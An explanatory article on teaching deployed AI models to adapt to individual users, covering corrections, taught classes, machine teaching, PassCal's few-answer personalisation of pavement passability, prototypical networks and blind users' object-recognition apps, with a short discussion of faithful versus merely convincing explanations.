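# Teaching deployed AI models to fit individual users, and the problem of personalising their explanations

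## What it means to teach a model that is already in use

A company usually trains one machine-learning model on examples from a great many people and ships it to everyone. The shipped version, before any one user has changed its behaviour, is the base model. Adaptation is any lasting change in the system's behaviour for one user. The system can store that change in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), in a rule, or in a line of saved text. Research on how ordinary users make such changes is mostly called interactive machine learning. A neighbouring field, explainable AI, studies how to explain to people why a model produced a given output. The two fields overlap because a person who can see a model's reasons may want to correct them, and because an explanation that helps one reader can be useless to another.

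An invented user, Marta, can help distinguish the problems. She has low vision and uses a phone app that names household objects through the camera, warns her of obstacles on the floor and, on request, shows the reason for a label as a heat map over the photograph. She has five complaints. The app has no class for her hand-cranked coffee grinder, so it labels it a pepper mill. It warns her about the shoes in the hall, which have been in the same spot for ten years and which she doesn't consider an obstacle. It mistakes salt for sugar. It identifies the kettle correctly, but a friend tells her that the heat map highlights the wall tiles behind it. Finally, heat maps are no use to her because of her low vision.

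### Five changes a user may want

The salt example is the simplest because it concerns a fact about the tin. Anyone who reads the label can supply that fact, and the same fix would be right for every other user. Marta gives a correction, which is a signal that an output, or the reason given for it, was wrong. A correction usually includes the right output or reason.

No such fact settles the question of the shoes, and Marta wants the app to judge them differently. People often disagree about such judgements, even when their needs are similar. Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Passable for Whom?*, analysed a survey in which 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters judged whether they could get past the barriers in the same 50 street photographs. At least 80% of people agreed in only about one in seven combinations of photograph and mobility aid. Among both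 cane and walker users, a person's own tendency explained 27% of the variation in answers, while the photograph explained 14% for cane users and 18% for walker users. Their method keeps one description of the scene for everybody and learns separately what that description means for each person. For Marta, the app would still detect shoes on the floor and change only whether they count as an obstacle.

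The grinder needs a taught class, a category that the user adds after deployment. A classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, typically has two parts. A large network first turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A much smaller component then uses those numbers to choose the class. Adding a class may therefore require no change to the large network. The app can average the embeddings of a few photographs of the grinder into a prototype and compare later photographs with it. The heavier alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights by training it further on new examples. Find My Things, an app with which blind people teach a phone to recognise their own belongings, meets this need for taught classes.

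The kettle is a stranger case, because the output is correct. If the model relies on the tiles, though, it will probably fail when Marta puts the kettle on the table, so she has good grounds to correct the reason. She can do that only if something shows her the model's reason. An explainer is a method that produces an account of a model's output, such as a list of how much each input feature counted. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) describes CAIPI, a framework that runs the explainer LIME and shows the user its results for feedback. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) recounts an older experiment with a text classifier. A bar graph showed users that the classifier tied the word "job" more closely to news than to résumés, and a user who disagreed could drag the bars to fix it. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more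 accurate this way, although all ran into obstacles, such as picking the right word out of thousands.

In her last complaint, Marta asks for a personalised explanation, one whose content, detail, wording or timing suits a particular reader, such as a spoken sentence instead of a heat map. Personalising an explanation leaves the model unchanged, but it is easily confused with correcting a reason because both start from an explanation that the user dislikes. *Editable XAI* (2026) usefully distinguishes interactive explanations, which let a user ask the system further questions to understand it better, from interactive machine learning, which changes what the model does. A clearer sentence about the tiles would not help the model recognise the kettle on the table.

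### The teaching loop

All the changes to the model itself can run through the same cycle. Interactive teaching is that cycle, repeated:

1. The system receives an input. Marta photographs the grinder.
2. Marta gives a signal: a name, an answer to a question, a correction or a reason.
3. The system updates whatever it keeps about her, be it weights, a prototype, a rule or text.
4. The new behaviour shows. She points the phone at the grinder again, this time from the other side.
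5. She responds to what she now hears, and her response is the signal for the next round.

Crayons is an early working version, made for people who wanted to control software through a camera but knew no image processing. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, describe its loop as "paint, view, correct". To build a hand tracker, the user paints a few pixels of a photograph as skin and a few as background. The program trains a classifier on them and overlays its prediction for every pixel on the photograph. The user then paints over the mistakes. Five people with brief training each built four classifiers, stopping work on each when it matched a careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels. On average, the laser spot classifier took 39 seconds to build and the skin classifier took 5 minutes 20 seconds. The sample was tiny, as Fails and Olsen admit, but the alternative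 was days or months of programming.

The loop needed a new classifier within one to three seconds, so they used a shortcut that produced somewhat worse classifiers from the same data. They expected that a person who saw errors at once would correct them faster than a better algorithm would avoid them. Consistent with this, users who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than those who laboured over many pixels between rounds.

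The third step contains an ambiguity that has become more pressing now that people teach in sentences. A user can use the same words to correct one output or to change future ones, and the system has to work out which the user meant. Suppose a user reads a long answer from a chatbot and types "be concise". *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows how two leading chatbots handled this request. One shortened the answer, and the other promised to keep later replies short but left the answer as it was.

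In the fourth step, Marta hears what the app does with the objects in front of her but nothing about how it handles others. According to *Interactive Machine Learning for End-User Innovation* (Bernardo, Zbyszyński and colleagues, 2017), one of the main difficulties for people who customise systems themselves is telling how well the model will work later and where it is likely to fail. The paper also recommends several levels of undo. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) provides some evidence for this concern. It combined human experiments with simulations of users choosing which features a sentiment classifier should use, and found that on average their changes failed to improve the model and might harm its performance on new text. The study covers only one task and one kind of change, but it shows that a round of teaching doesn't always help.

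The person also changes during the loop. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who, while training a program to recognise her bowing gestures, discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) discuss a subtler case, which they call concept evolution. Suppose someone is teaching a classifier to find web pages about gardening. She labels botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they don't belong, so her early labels are now wrong, although they reflected what she thought at the time. Most learning algorithms assume a fixed target, but a user who is still working out what she means by "obstacle" doesn't have one.

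### Who chooses the examples

Research on teaching models divides roughly by who chooses the model's next examples. In active learning, the system chooses the examples and the person labels them, while in machine teaching the person chooses them. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system both act, in short cycles.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose Marta's app should announce when the laundry basket is full. The camera yields a fullness score between 0 and 1, and Marta calls the basket full when the score is above a cut-off θ*. The app must find an estimate θ̂ close to θ*. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) solve an abstract version of this problem for three ways of getting labels, assuming the labels contain no mistakes.

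- With n baskets picked at random, neighbouring scores lie about 1/n apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere in the gap between the fullest "not full" and the emptiest "full". The error |θ̂ − θ*| therefore shrinks like 1/n. An error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels.
- With active learning, the system asks about the middle of the range that is still open, and each answer rules out half of it. The error shrinks like 1/2ⁿ, so about 10 questions are enough.
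- With an ideal teacher, two examples do it: one basket just below the cut-off and one just above, no more than 0.001 apart. Two remain enough however small the permitted error.

Marta may not be able to replace a thousand labels with two, because the ideal teacher knows θ* exactly and she probably doesn't. The teacher must also know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a straight line through the origin, y = θ*x. One correct point on the line teaches the slope to a learner that uses ordinary least squares. A learner that uses ridge regression, a common variant that pulls its estimates towards zero with a strength λ, will learn too shallow a slope from the same point. To teach it θ*, the teacher has to report the false value y = θ*x + λθ*/x. With a true slope of 2, x = 1 and λ = 1, the correct value of 2 teaches a slope of 1, so the teacher has to report 4 instead.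 Users of a household app don't know λ, and few would think of deliberately giving the app a false answer.

Active learning requires less work from the person, but its gains on real data are smaller than the halving argument suggests. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the usual method, uncertainty sampling, in which the system asks about the example it is least sure how to label. On an artificial set of 400 points, accuracy after 30 labels was 0.7 when the points were picked at random and 0.9 when the system chose them. On real messages about baseball and hockey, the figures were 0.73 and 0.81, which is still a useful gain for the same effort. However, the method assumes the person is always available and always right, and people who taught a robot this way found the stream of questions annoying.

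"Machine teaching" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. For Zhu and colleagues, it is the optimisation problem of finding the smallest training set that produces a known target. For Simard and colleagues, it is the study of making human teachers more productive, with tools for splitting a concept into parts or going back to an earlier version. Marta needs machine teaching in this second sense. Mosqueira-Rey, Alonso-Ríos and Baamonde-Lozano (2021), in *Integrating Iterative Machine Teaching and Active Learning into the Machine Learning Loop*, separate the two meanings and sort the approaches by who controls the learning. The system controls it in active learning, the human expert controls it in machine teaching, and they share control in interactive machine learning. In a related arrangement, called mixed initiative, either the user or the system may start the next step. Marta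 corrects the app when she notices an error, and the app may ask her about a doubtful label.

### From brushstrokes to sentences

The name "interactive machine learning" is older than Crayons. Ware and colleagues used it in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), a paper about letting experts in a subject build classifiers themselves instead of handing over data and waiting. Fails and Olsen brought the name into research on human-computer interaction with a second paper on Crayons, *Interactive machine learning* (2003), which contrasted the cycle of training, viewing and correcting with classical machine learning. By 2014 there were enough interactive systems for Amershi and colleagues to describe what they had in common. Their updates are rapid (the model changes at once), focused (only one aspect changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). Amershi and colleagues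 argued more broadly that researchers had to study users as closely as algorithms, because each influences the other.

In all these systems, people taught mainly with labels, brushstrokes, gestures and sliders. Plain language came into use slowly. *Socratic Students* (2025) traces early work, from about 2017 to 2020, in which a person gave a model a single instruction with no exchange afterwards. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, then let people adapt a system by writing to it. *Talking Back* (2025) points out that users can now introduce concepts that nobody built into the system and give reasons for their preferences. The same paper identifies the main difficulty as getting this free text into the system's memory and learning, which is again the third step of the loop.

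Instructing a model in ordinary language seems to have improved the first round of teaching more than the later ones. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal filters for social media by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. The instructions produced the best filters. But participants had trouble refining a first version whichever method they used, and some ended up pasting labelled examples into their instructions or wording the instructions like rules.

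Klissarov and colleagues studied those later rounds with four models from 2025, GPT-5 and three from the Gemini 2.5 family. A second model, which could see the correct solution, commented on each wrong attempt at a hard problem without giving the answer away. Many problems remained unsolved even after several rounds of comments. But training on such dialogues improved the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability to use comments, bringing it close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A computer can check the answers to those problems but not Marta's view of her shoes, so it is unclear how far the result applies to personal teaching.

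### Explanations that are true and explanations that convince

Suppose the app recognised the kettle from the tiles on the wall. If Marta asks why, she would find an explanation that mentions the spout and handle more convincing than one that mentions the tiles, but the first would be false. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing. A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model's output depended on. Researchers can probe this by, for instance, covering the tiles and seeing whether the label changes. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, or only one of the two.

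Personalisation can blur this difference. To fit an explanation to Marta, the system needs a user model, a stored estimate of her knowledge, goals or preferences. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) shows one way to get such an estimate for a chatbot, by condensing each user's long conversation history into a short written persona. Many uses of the estimate are harmless. For example, the system can speak the explanation aloud, or name only the two strongest influences out of ten, without saying anything untrue. But if designers judge the explanation by whether Marta is satisfied, they will prefer the sentence about the spout, and she will have no reason to correct a model that is relying on her wall.

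This leaves the questions of what one person can teach a model with the few examples, answers and corrections they have the patience to give, and whether an explanation can suit that person and still be true.

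## Learning one person's judgement from a few answers

Marta's app has to learn which of the things it recognises count as obstacles for her, using only the few questions she is willing to answer. A new class with its own prototype wouldn't help, because the app already recognises the shoes in her hall. Research on pavements provides a good test of how far a few answers can go. Maia and colleagues built a system called PassCal, which asks a new person about a handful of street photographs and then predicts whether they would say they could pass the barriers in other photographs.

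Maia and colleagues analysed a survey that Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) ran for *Accessibility for Whom?*. The barriers in the photographs included parked scooters, cracked slabs and missing kerb ramps. Squeezing past a pole counted as passing, but respondents were meant to answer "no" if they could not pass a barrier comfortably. Of the 8,883 answers in the PassCal study, 50% were "yes", 38% "no" and 12% "unsure". The answers took the respondents about 56 hours, and Li and colleagues had to remove 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups.

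Asking people only which aid they use would be easier, but it isn't enough to learn their individual judgement. Seeing a surface problem, a narrow pavement or an object in the way in a photograph moved between 30% and 60% of people's answers in the opposite direction from their group's.

### From a photograph to a personal prediction

PassCal first describes the photograph without using any respondent's judgement of it. Part of the description comes from a detector that Maia and colleagues trained on 14,893 labels from Project Sidewalk, a website where volunteers mark and rate pavement problems in street-level images. The detector estimates ten properties of the scene, including the type of barrier and its severity. The other part comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Maia and colleagues gave it the photograph, asked whether someone with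 a mobility aid could pass, and recorded its internal numbers at the point where its answer would begin. They discarded the answer and condensed the numbers into a 16-number embedding. Together, the two parts describe each scene with 26 numbers, which are the same for every respondent.

A group model turns these numbers into the probabilities of "yes", "unsure" and "no" for users of one kind of aid. It first computes a passability score:

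η = w·x + δ·s

Here x is the 26 numbers, w is the group's weight for each, s is the ten properties, and δ is one person's adjustments to the weights of those properties. The probability of "no" is σ(τ₀ − η), where τ₀ is a cut-off and the S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. A second, higher cut-off separates "unsure" from "yes". Maia and colleagues learned w and the cut-offs from other people's answers. Someone who minds narrow pavements more than most cane users do would get a negative δ for narrowness.

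People also differ in how they answer, whatever the scene. Some say "no" readily, and some hardly ever say "unsure". PassCal handles this with a personal response calibration, which adjusts the probability P(c) of each answer c:

q(c) ∝ exp(β log P(c) + o_c)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The offset o_c makes an answer more or less likely, and the three offsets sum to zero. The number β sets how confident the prediction is.

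Suppose the group model predicts "yes" with probability 0.5, "unsure" with 0.1 and "no" with 0.4, and a strict person has offsets of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, with β = 1. The offsets multiply the three probabilities by about 0.61, 1 and 1.65, which gives 0.303, 0.100 and 0.659. Dividing by their sum gives 0.29, 0.09 and 0.62. The most likely answer changes from "yes" to "no" for the same description of the scene. With zero offsets and β = 2, the group prediction becomes 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38, which suits someone who follows the group's leanings more consistently than most.

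### Why the estimate starts from the group

PassCal has 13 personal numbers to estimate: ten property weights, β and two free offsets (the third follows from the other two). Eight answers can't settle 13 numbers. Many different settings would fit the eight answers perfectly and predict the ninth badly. PassCal therefore chooses the δ that minimises

−Σ log P(yₖ) + λ‖δ‖²

where yₖ is the person's k-th answer. The first term is small when the model makes the person's actual answers probable. The second grows as δ moves away from zero, which is the group's position, and λ sets how strongly it counts. PassCal then estimates the response calibration from the same answers, pulling the offsets towards 0 and β towards 1. With no answers, everyone gets the group prediction, so the group model serves as the base model.

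Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. Suppose people differ in one number, their true strictness, which varies around the group average with variance v, and a person's single answers vary around their own true strictness with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate after n answers gives the person's own average a weight of n/(n + σ²/v) and the group average the rest. If σ² is four times v, the person's own average gets a weight of one fifth after one answer, two thirds after eight and five sixths after twenty.

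Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, found a similar pattern in people's taste in pictures. Their method learns the average taste and the common ways people differ from it from other raters, so a new person's ratings mostly serve to show which of those differences apply to them. They measured how well the predicted ranking of unseen pictures matched the person's own, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. For photographs, a model fitted only to a person's ten ratings scored 0.325, compared with 0.640 using only the other raters' data and 0.648 using both.

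So the prediction works when it draws on the group, but on photographs the ten personal ratings barely improved it. On artworks, where tastes differ more, they raised the score from 0.421 to 0.532. Asking for a few answers seems worthwhile mainly where people really disagree, as they do about pavements.

### What eight answers were worth

Maia and colleagues measured PassCal with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability predicted for each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer the person gave, 0 for the other two). A perfect prediction scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and giving every answer a probability of one third always scores 0.67. If the strict person in the example says "no", the group prediction scores 0.62 and the personal one 0.23. If they say "yes", the group prediction scores 0.42 and the personal one 0.90, so personalising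 in the wrong direction makes the score much worse.

In the tests, the group model had seen neither the person nor the photographs on which it was scored. Lower scores are better.

| Basis of the prediction | No answers | 8 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassCal | 0.550 | 0.479 | 0.457 |
| Response calibration, ignoring the photograph | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| Model fitted to one person alone | – | 0.550 | 0.521 |
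| Qwen3-VL-8B with the answers in its prompt | – | 0.562 | 0.546 |
| Other people's answers to the same photograph | 0.514 | – | – |

The model fitted to one person alone needed eight answers to do as well as PassCal did with none. It follows a method from *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026). In that paper, the method worked well when each person had rated 100 pictures.

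The prediction in the last row used answers from 18 to 42 other users of the same aid about the same photograph. PassCal still beat it on average, using eight of the person's own answers about different photographs. But those eight answers improved the predictions for only 68% of people.

A single offset for strictness achieved 0.057 of the 0.070 improvement on its own. Adding the ten property weights to the response calibration improved the score by only 0.004 with eight answers and 0.007 with twenty. PassCal had mostly learned how readily a person says "no", and little about which barriers bother them. Adjusting for strictness would be a poor fix for Marta, who objects to warnings about one pair of shoes. If the app treated her as less strict, it might also stop warning her about a bag on the stairs.

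The property weights are easy to read because each belongs to a named property, but these properties aren't necessarily the true components of a person's judgement. The predictions were about as good when Maia and colleagues instead attached the personal weights to ten random mixtures of the 26 numbers.

Some of the remaining error came from the detector and had nothing to do with the person. With eight answers, replacing the detector's properties with those that Project Sidewalk volunteers had recorded lowered the score from 0.479 to 0.463. The detector had correctly identified only two of the six missing kerb ramps.

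People who use walkers (0.115) and canes (0.096) gained the most. For the 22 scooter users, even twenty answers brought no statistically clear gain. Across all aids, people with unusual answers benefited most. The quarter whose answers were furthest from the average gained 0.157, compared with 0.039 for the half whose answers were closest to it.

Personal ratings can help people who disagree with others the most and still leave them with worse predictions, because these people start so far behind. In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, 100 personal ratings helped the raters who agreed least with the crowd almost twice as much as raters in general, but their final score was still only 0.524, compared with 0.676 for raters in general. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of text ratings and also found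 worse predictions for people who disagree with others. Pulling predictions towards the group also does the most harm to someone who resembles nobody in it.

### Putting the answers in a prompt

An alternative to fitting is to show a vision-language model the person's eight photographs and answers before asking about a new one. Maia and colleagues tried this with the same Qwen model that supplies PassCal's embedding. The raw score was 0.766, partly because the model's probabilities were badly calibrated. They corrected the probabilities using similar prompts from other people, which improved the score to 0.562. PassCal did better, scoring 0.472 on the same test splits. A version of Qwen four times as large did no better than the original, and telling the model how often the person had said "yes", "unsure" and "no" helped only slightly.

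Prompting did match a fitted model on another task. Project Sidewalk's volunteers also differ in how severe they consider a problem, so Maia and colleagues predicted the severity ratings of 95 volunteers from eight of each volunteer's earlier ratings. The prompted model scored 0.615 and the fitted one 0.613. They attribute this to volunteers differing mostly in how strict they are, which a prompt can convey, whereas a judgement of passability depends on the person and the scene together.

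This can't be the whole explanation, because strictness also accounted for most of PassCal's gain on passability. Even the response calibration that ignored the photograph scored 0.521 there with eight answers, well ahead of the prompted model. So the prompted model also made poor use of the person's strictness.

Language models show a similar weakness on surveys. Ahn, Mao and Lee (*Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026) examined how well models predict a person's answers from a description that includes the person's earlier survey responses. In one dataset, about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, which let the researchers separate stable differences between people from noise. The model recovered about a third of a person's general tendency to answer high or low, but only a tenth of the stable differences specific to a question, which were 8.5 times as large as the general tendency.

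An ordinary regression on the same records explained 15% of the variation between people, against 5% for the language model. The regression had the advantage of also learning from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. PassCal has a similar advantage, because its group model learns from many people how a scene relates to an answer, while the prompt contains eight examples from one person. Prompting may look weaker partly because the prompt lacks this information.

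Giving the model a person's reasons may help. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked 32 trained annotators to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and later explain their choices aloud. With eight past choices and explanations in the prompt, the best set-up predicted 58% of an annotator's judgements about harmlessness, up from 48% without them. But overall, the prompted models did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed the annotator's most common choice.

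The best evidence for prompting comes from a model trained to use a person's past answers. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) trained a language model on prompts that each contained one rater's past labels, and it came first overall in a contest on predicting individual judgements. Its predictions of whether a rater would find an online reply ironic were wrong 28.9% of the time. The same model without the extra training was wrong 33.6% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common label (31.6%). However, as the organisers note in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore doesn't show that the method would work for a new user.

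Prompting may work better with stronger models, since none of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. For now, it is safer to have the large model describe the scene and a small fitted model represent the person.

### Limiting the wrong statements

A probability of 0.62 is little help to a person facing a kerb, so PassCal outputs "passable" when q(yes) reaches one threshold, "blocked" when q(no) reaches another, and "depends on you" otherwise. It sets the thresholds by conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) for limiting a model's average error without assuming that its probabilities are accurate.

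To set the threshold for "passable", Maia and colleagues used n people whose answers had not trained the group model. For each of them, they found the share of all test scenes that PassCal would call passable although the person had answered "no" (an answer of "unsure" didn't count as an error). This share can only fall as the threshold t rises, because a higher threshold removes "passable" statements and never adds any. If L̄(t) is the average share over the n people, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

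n/(n + 1) · L̄(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05

The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which PassCal calls every scene passable and the next person answers "no" to all of them. L̄(t) must be at most about 3.2% with 54 people and zero with 19. With fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies. If a threshold qualifies and the new person is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any of the n + 1 people could equally well have been the new one, the expected share of wrong "passable" statements for that person is at most 5%. A separate 5% limit applies to "blocked" statements.

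At this level of risk, PassCal gave a definite statement for 27% of scenes when it had no answers from the person and for 42% when it had eight. The person therefore hears "depends on you" less often under the same limit on errors, which is perhaps the clearest practical benefit of the eight answers.

Even so, people answered "no" to 13.6% of the scenes that PassCal called passable. This doesn't break the 5% limit, because the limit counts errors as a share of all scenes, and wrong "passable" statements made up 3.5% of all scenes. The two figures imply that PassCal called about 26 in every 100 scenes passable and was wrong about 3.5 of those 26. Someone who has just heard "passable" cares how often that statement is wrong, and the method puts no limit on that rate.

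The limit is also an average over people. The error rate among "passable" statements was 11% for cane and walker users but 29% for scooter users. Separate thresholds for each aid would restore the 5% limit within each group, but that takes at least 19 people per group for calibration alone, and the survey had only 22 scooter users for training, calibration and testing. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new streets, since Maia and colleagues calibrated and tested the thresholds on the same scenes. A statement counts as "wrong" if it contradicts what a person said about a photograph, which may differ from what they could do on the street. Maia and colleagues therefore warn against treating PassCal as a navigation safety system, and say that real use would require cautious thresholds for each group, calibrated on more people than any public dataset contains.

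## Teaching a model a new class from a few examples

PassCal adjusts how a system judges things it already recognises, but to recognise Marta's coffee grinder, the app has to be taught a new class. Adding a class to a conventional network requires hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs, and Marta might be willing to take five. If the app retrained its whole network on those five, the network would probably memorise them and fail to recognise the grinder in a sixth. Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to train models with so few examples.

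### Comparing a photograph with an average

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a simple method that teachable apps later adopted. Its main part is a feature extractor, the large network that turns a photograph x into an embedding f(x). The developer trains the extractor once and then freezes it, so that nothing the user does can change its weights. Teaching and recognition take four steps:

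1. The extractor turns each of the n teaching photographs into an embedding.
2. The app averages these embeddings into the prototype of the new class: c = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ).
3. For a new photograph, the app computes the squared distance to the prototype of every class k: dₖ = ‖f(x) − cₖ‖².
4. A softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1, converts the distances: P(k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ).

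Real embeddings are long (Snell and colleagues used 1,600 numbers for photographs), but two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose an app stores prototypes for keys at (1, 2) and a wallet at (5, 2). Its owner teaches it to recognise her earbuds from two photographs, whose embeddings are (3, 5) and (3, 7), so the new prototype is their average, (3, 6). Later she photographs the earbuds again, and the embedding is (3, 4.5). The squared distance to the earbuds prototype is 0² + 1.5² = 2.25, and the squared distance to each of the other two is 2² + 2.5² = 10.25. Since exp(−2.25) is about 0.105 and exp(−10.25) is about 0.000035, the probability of earbuds is about 0.105 / (0.105 + 2 × 0.000035), or more than 0.999.

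There is a good reason for using the average. With squared distances, it is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. The method also turns out to be an ordinary linear classifier, the kind that forms the last layer of most image networks. Expanding the square gives

−‖f(x) − c‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2c·f(x) − ‖c‖²

The term −‖f(x)‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a set of weights, 2c, and a constant, −‖c‖². For the earbuds, the weights are (6, 12) and the constant is −45. Teaching a class therefore adds one row to the last layer, with values computed directly from the average, without training.

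This works only if the extractor places photographs of an object that was not in its training data close together. Snell and colleagues trained an extractor to do this with rounds that imitated the later task. Each round picked some classes at random, built prototypes from a few examples of each, and adjusted the extractor so that other examples landed nearer to the right prototype. Rounds with 20 classes gave better results than rounds with five, perhaps because they forced the extractor to make finer distinctions. In a test with five new classes of photographs, the network chose correctly 49% of the time after one example per class and 68% after five, compared with 20% for random guessing.

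Adding a new class doesn't move the old prototypes, but it can change how the app classifies photographs it would have assigned to the old classes. A photograph of keys at (2, 4) has a squared distance of 5 to the keys prototype and 13 to the wallet prototype, so the app at first gives keys a probability close to 1. The earbuds prototype is also at a squared distance of 5, so after it is added, the app gives keys and earbuds a probability of about one half each.

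### Objects that nobody has taught

Suppose the same camera now sees a stapler, which the owner never taught, and its embedding is (9, 9).

| Photograph | Squared distance to keys | To wallet | To earbuds | Probability of earbuds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds at (3, 4.5) | 10.25 | 10.25 | 2.25 | 0.9993 |
| Stapler at (9, 9) | 113 | 65 | 45 | 0.999999998 |

The app gives the stapler a higher probability of being earbuds than it gives the real earbuds. The softmax divides all the probability among the taught classes, and only the differences between an item's distances to those classes affect the result. The stapler is far from every class, but much closer to the earbuds than to the wallet. Requiring a higher probability before the app answers would make things worse, because any threshold high enough to reject the stapler would also reject the real earbuds.

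The app needs a rejection threshold on the distance itself. If it gives a label only when the nearest prototype is within a squared distance of 9, it still recognises the earbuds, at 2.25, and gives no label for the stapler, at 45.

This threshold is much harder to choose without knowing the answer in advance. Both teaching photographs lie at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype, so a threshold based on them alone could reject the real earbuds at 2.25. Two photographs taken in the same minute give little idea of how the earbuds will look at the bottom of a dark bag. A looser threshold accepts more views of the earbuds, but also more objects that aren't earbuds. No threshold can separate the user's earbuds from a colleague's of the same make, since both lie in the same place.

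### Retraining the network instead

Fine-tuning on the same few photographs adjusts the model in small steps, each reducing the error on those examples. Its main advantage is that it can learn a distinction the frozen embedding lacks. If the embedding maps grinders and pepper mills to the same point, averaging each class's examples will not separate them.

Fine-tuning is much slower than using prototypes. Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, in *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI*, timed both methods on the type of network they used in Find My Things. On a powerful graphics processor, prototypes took 2 seconds and fine-tuning took 36, because fine-tuning ran forwards and backwards through the network 50 times while prototypes needed a single forward run. Fine-tuning was also no more accurate, labelling 68.8% of video frames correctly compared with 69.8% for prototypes.

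Fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old classes while learning new ones. All the classes depend on the same weights, so changing the weights to recognise earbuds better can make the network worse at recognising keys if the training examples include no keys. Suppose that training on earbuds alone moved photographs of keys from around (1, 2) to around (2.5, 4.5), while the stored prototypes stayed where they were. The keys would then be at a squared distance of 8.5 from their own prototype and 2.5 from the earbuds' prototype, so the app would label them as earbuds.

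One remedy is to train on the old examples again together with the new ones. The app then has to keep every photograph Marta has used to teach it. Morrison and colleagues point out that this may raise privacy problems if the photographs are in the cloud and storage problems if they are on the phone.

Prototypes avoid the problem as long as the extractor stays frozen. But if the developer ships a better extractor, the stored prototypes no longer match its embeddings. The app must then rebuild them from the original photographs, or Marta must teach everything again.

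### Testing on blind people's own videos

Early research on few-shot learning mostly used sharp, well-centred pictures, which are a poor guide to what someone with low vision will film. For *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) gathered 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people who are blind or have low vision. The dataset has 2,996 "clean" videos, which show the object alone, and 826 cluttered ones, which show it among other things.

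ORBIT tests the recogniser on one user at a time, which shows how well it works for each user, something an average over all the objects could hide. The recogniser learns all of a user's objects from that user's clean videos, and then has to name the object in every frame of their other videos. The 17 test users had 158 objects in total, and none of their videos were used to train the extractor.

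Massiceti and colleagues compared four methods, including prototypes and fine-tuning. The methods labelled 65% to 71% of frames correctly on clean videos, but 50% to 54% on cluttered videos, which are closer to real use. The object was in view in about 95% of the cluttered frames, so its absence explains few of the errors. On these videos, fine-tuning beat prototypes by 53.7% to 50.3%, but it needed 100 times as much computation.

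Accuracy varied widely between users. For some test users, prototypes labelled only about a quarter of the cluttered frames correctly. Accuracy also fell as users had more objects, as one would expect if each new class competes with the old ones.

ORBIT doesn't test two difficulties that an app like Marta's would face. The recogniser learns all of a person's objects together, so the test can't show whether it would forget the keys when it was taught the earbuds a month later. Every test video is also of a taught object, so a recogniser isn't penalised for always naming one of them. Massiceti and colleagues mention the case where none of the user's objects is in the frame, but leave it for later research.

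### Find My Things

Morrison and colleagues used ORBIT to train the extractor for Find My Things, which guides blind people to their lost belongings. They designed the tool with eight blind or low-vision people aged 14 to 25. To teach it an object, the user touches the object with the phone, then draws the phone back towards their shoulder while it films. They do this four times, turning the object and placing it on different surfaces, such as a table, a chair and the floor. The phone vibrates and gives a spoken direction only if the object leaves the picture. The young designers preferred this to constant guidance, which they found tiring.

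The app records a frame every 2 millimetres of movement and selects 20 from each of the four videos. It averages the embeddings of these 80 frames into a prototype, which takes about 3 seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro and 8 seconds on an iPhone 8. Larger networks were somewhat more accurate but much slower on a phone. Morrison and colleagues chose the small network so that users could test an object immediately and teach it again if the result was poor.

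The user moves the phone around the room to find the object. The app cuts each camera picture into boxes of different sizes and compares each box with the prototype. Boxes above a medium confidence threshold mark where the object probably is. If that position falls in a box above a second, higher threshold, the app starts guiding the user with beeps and vibrations.

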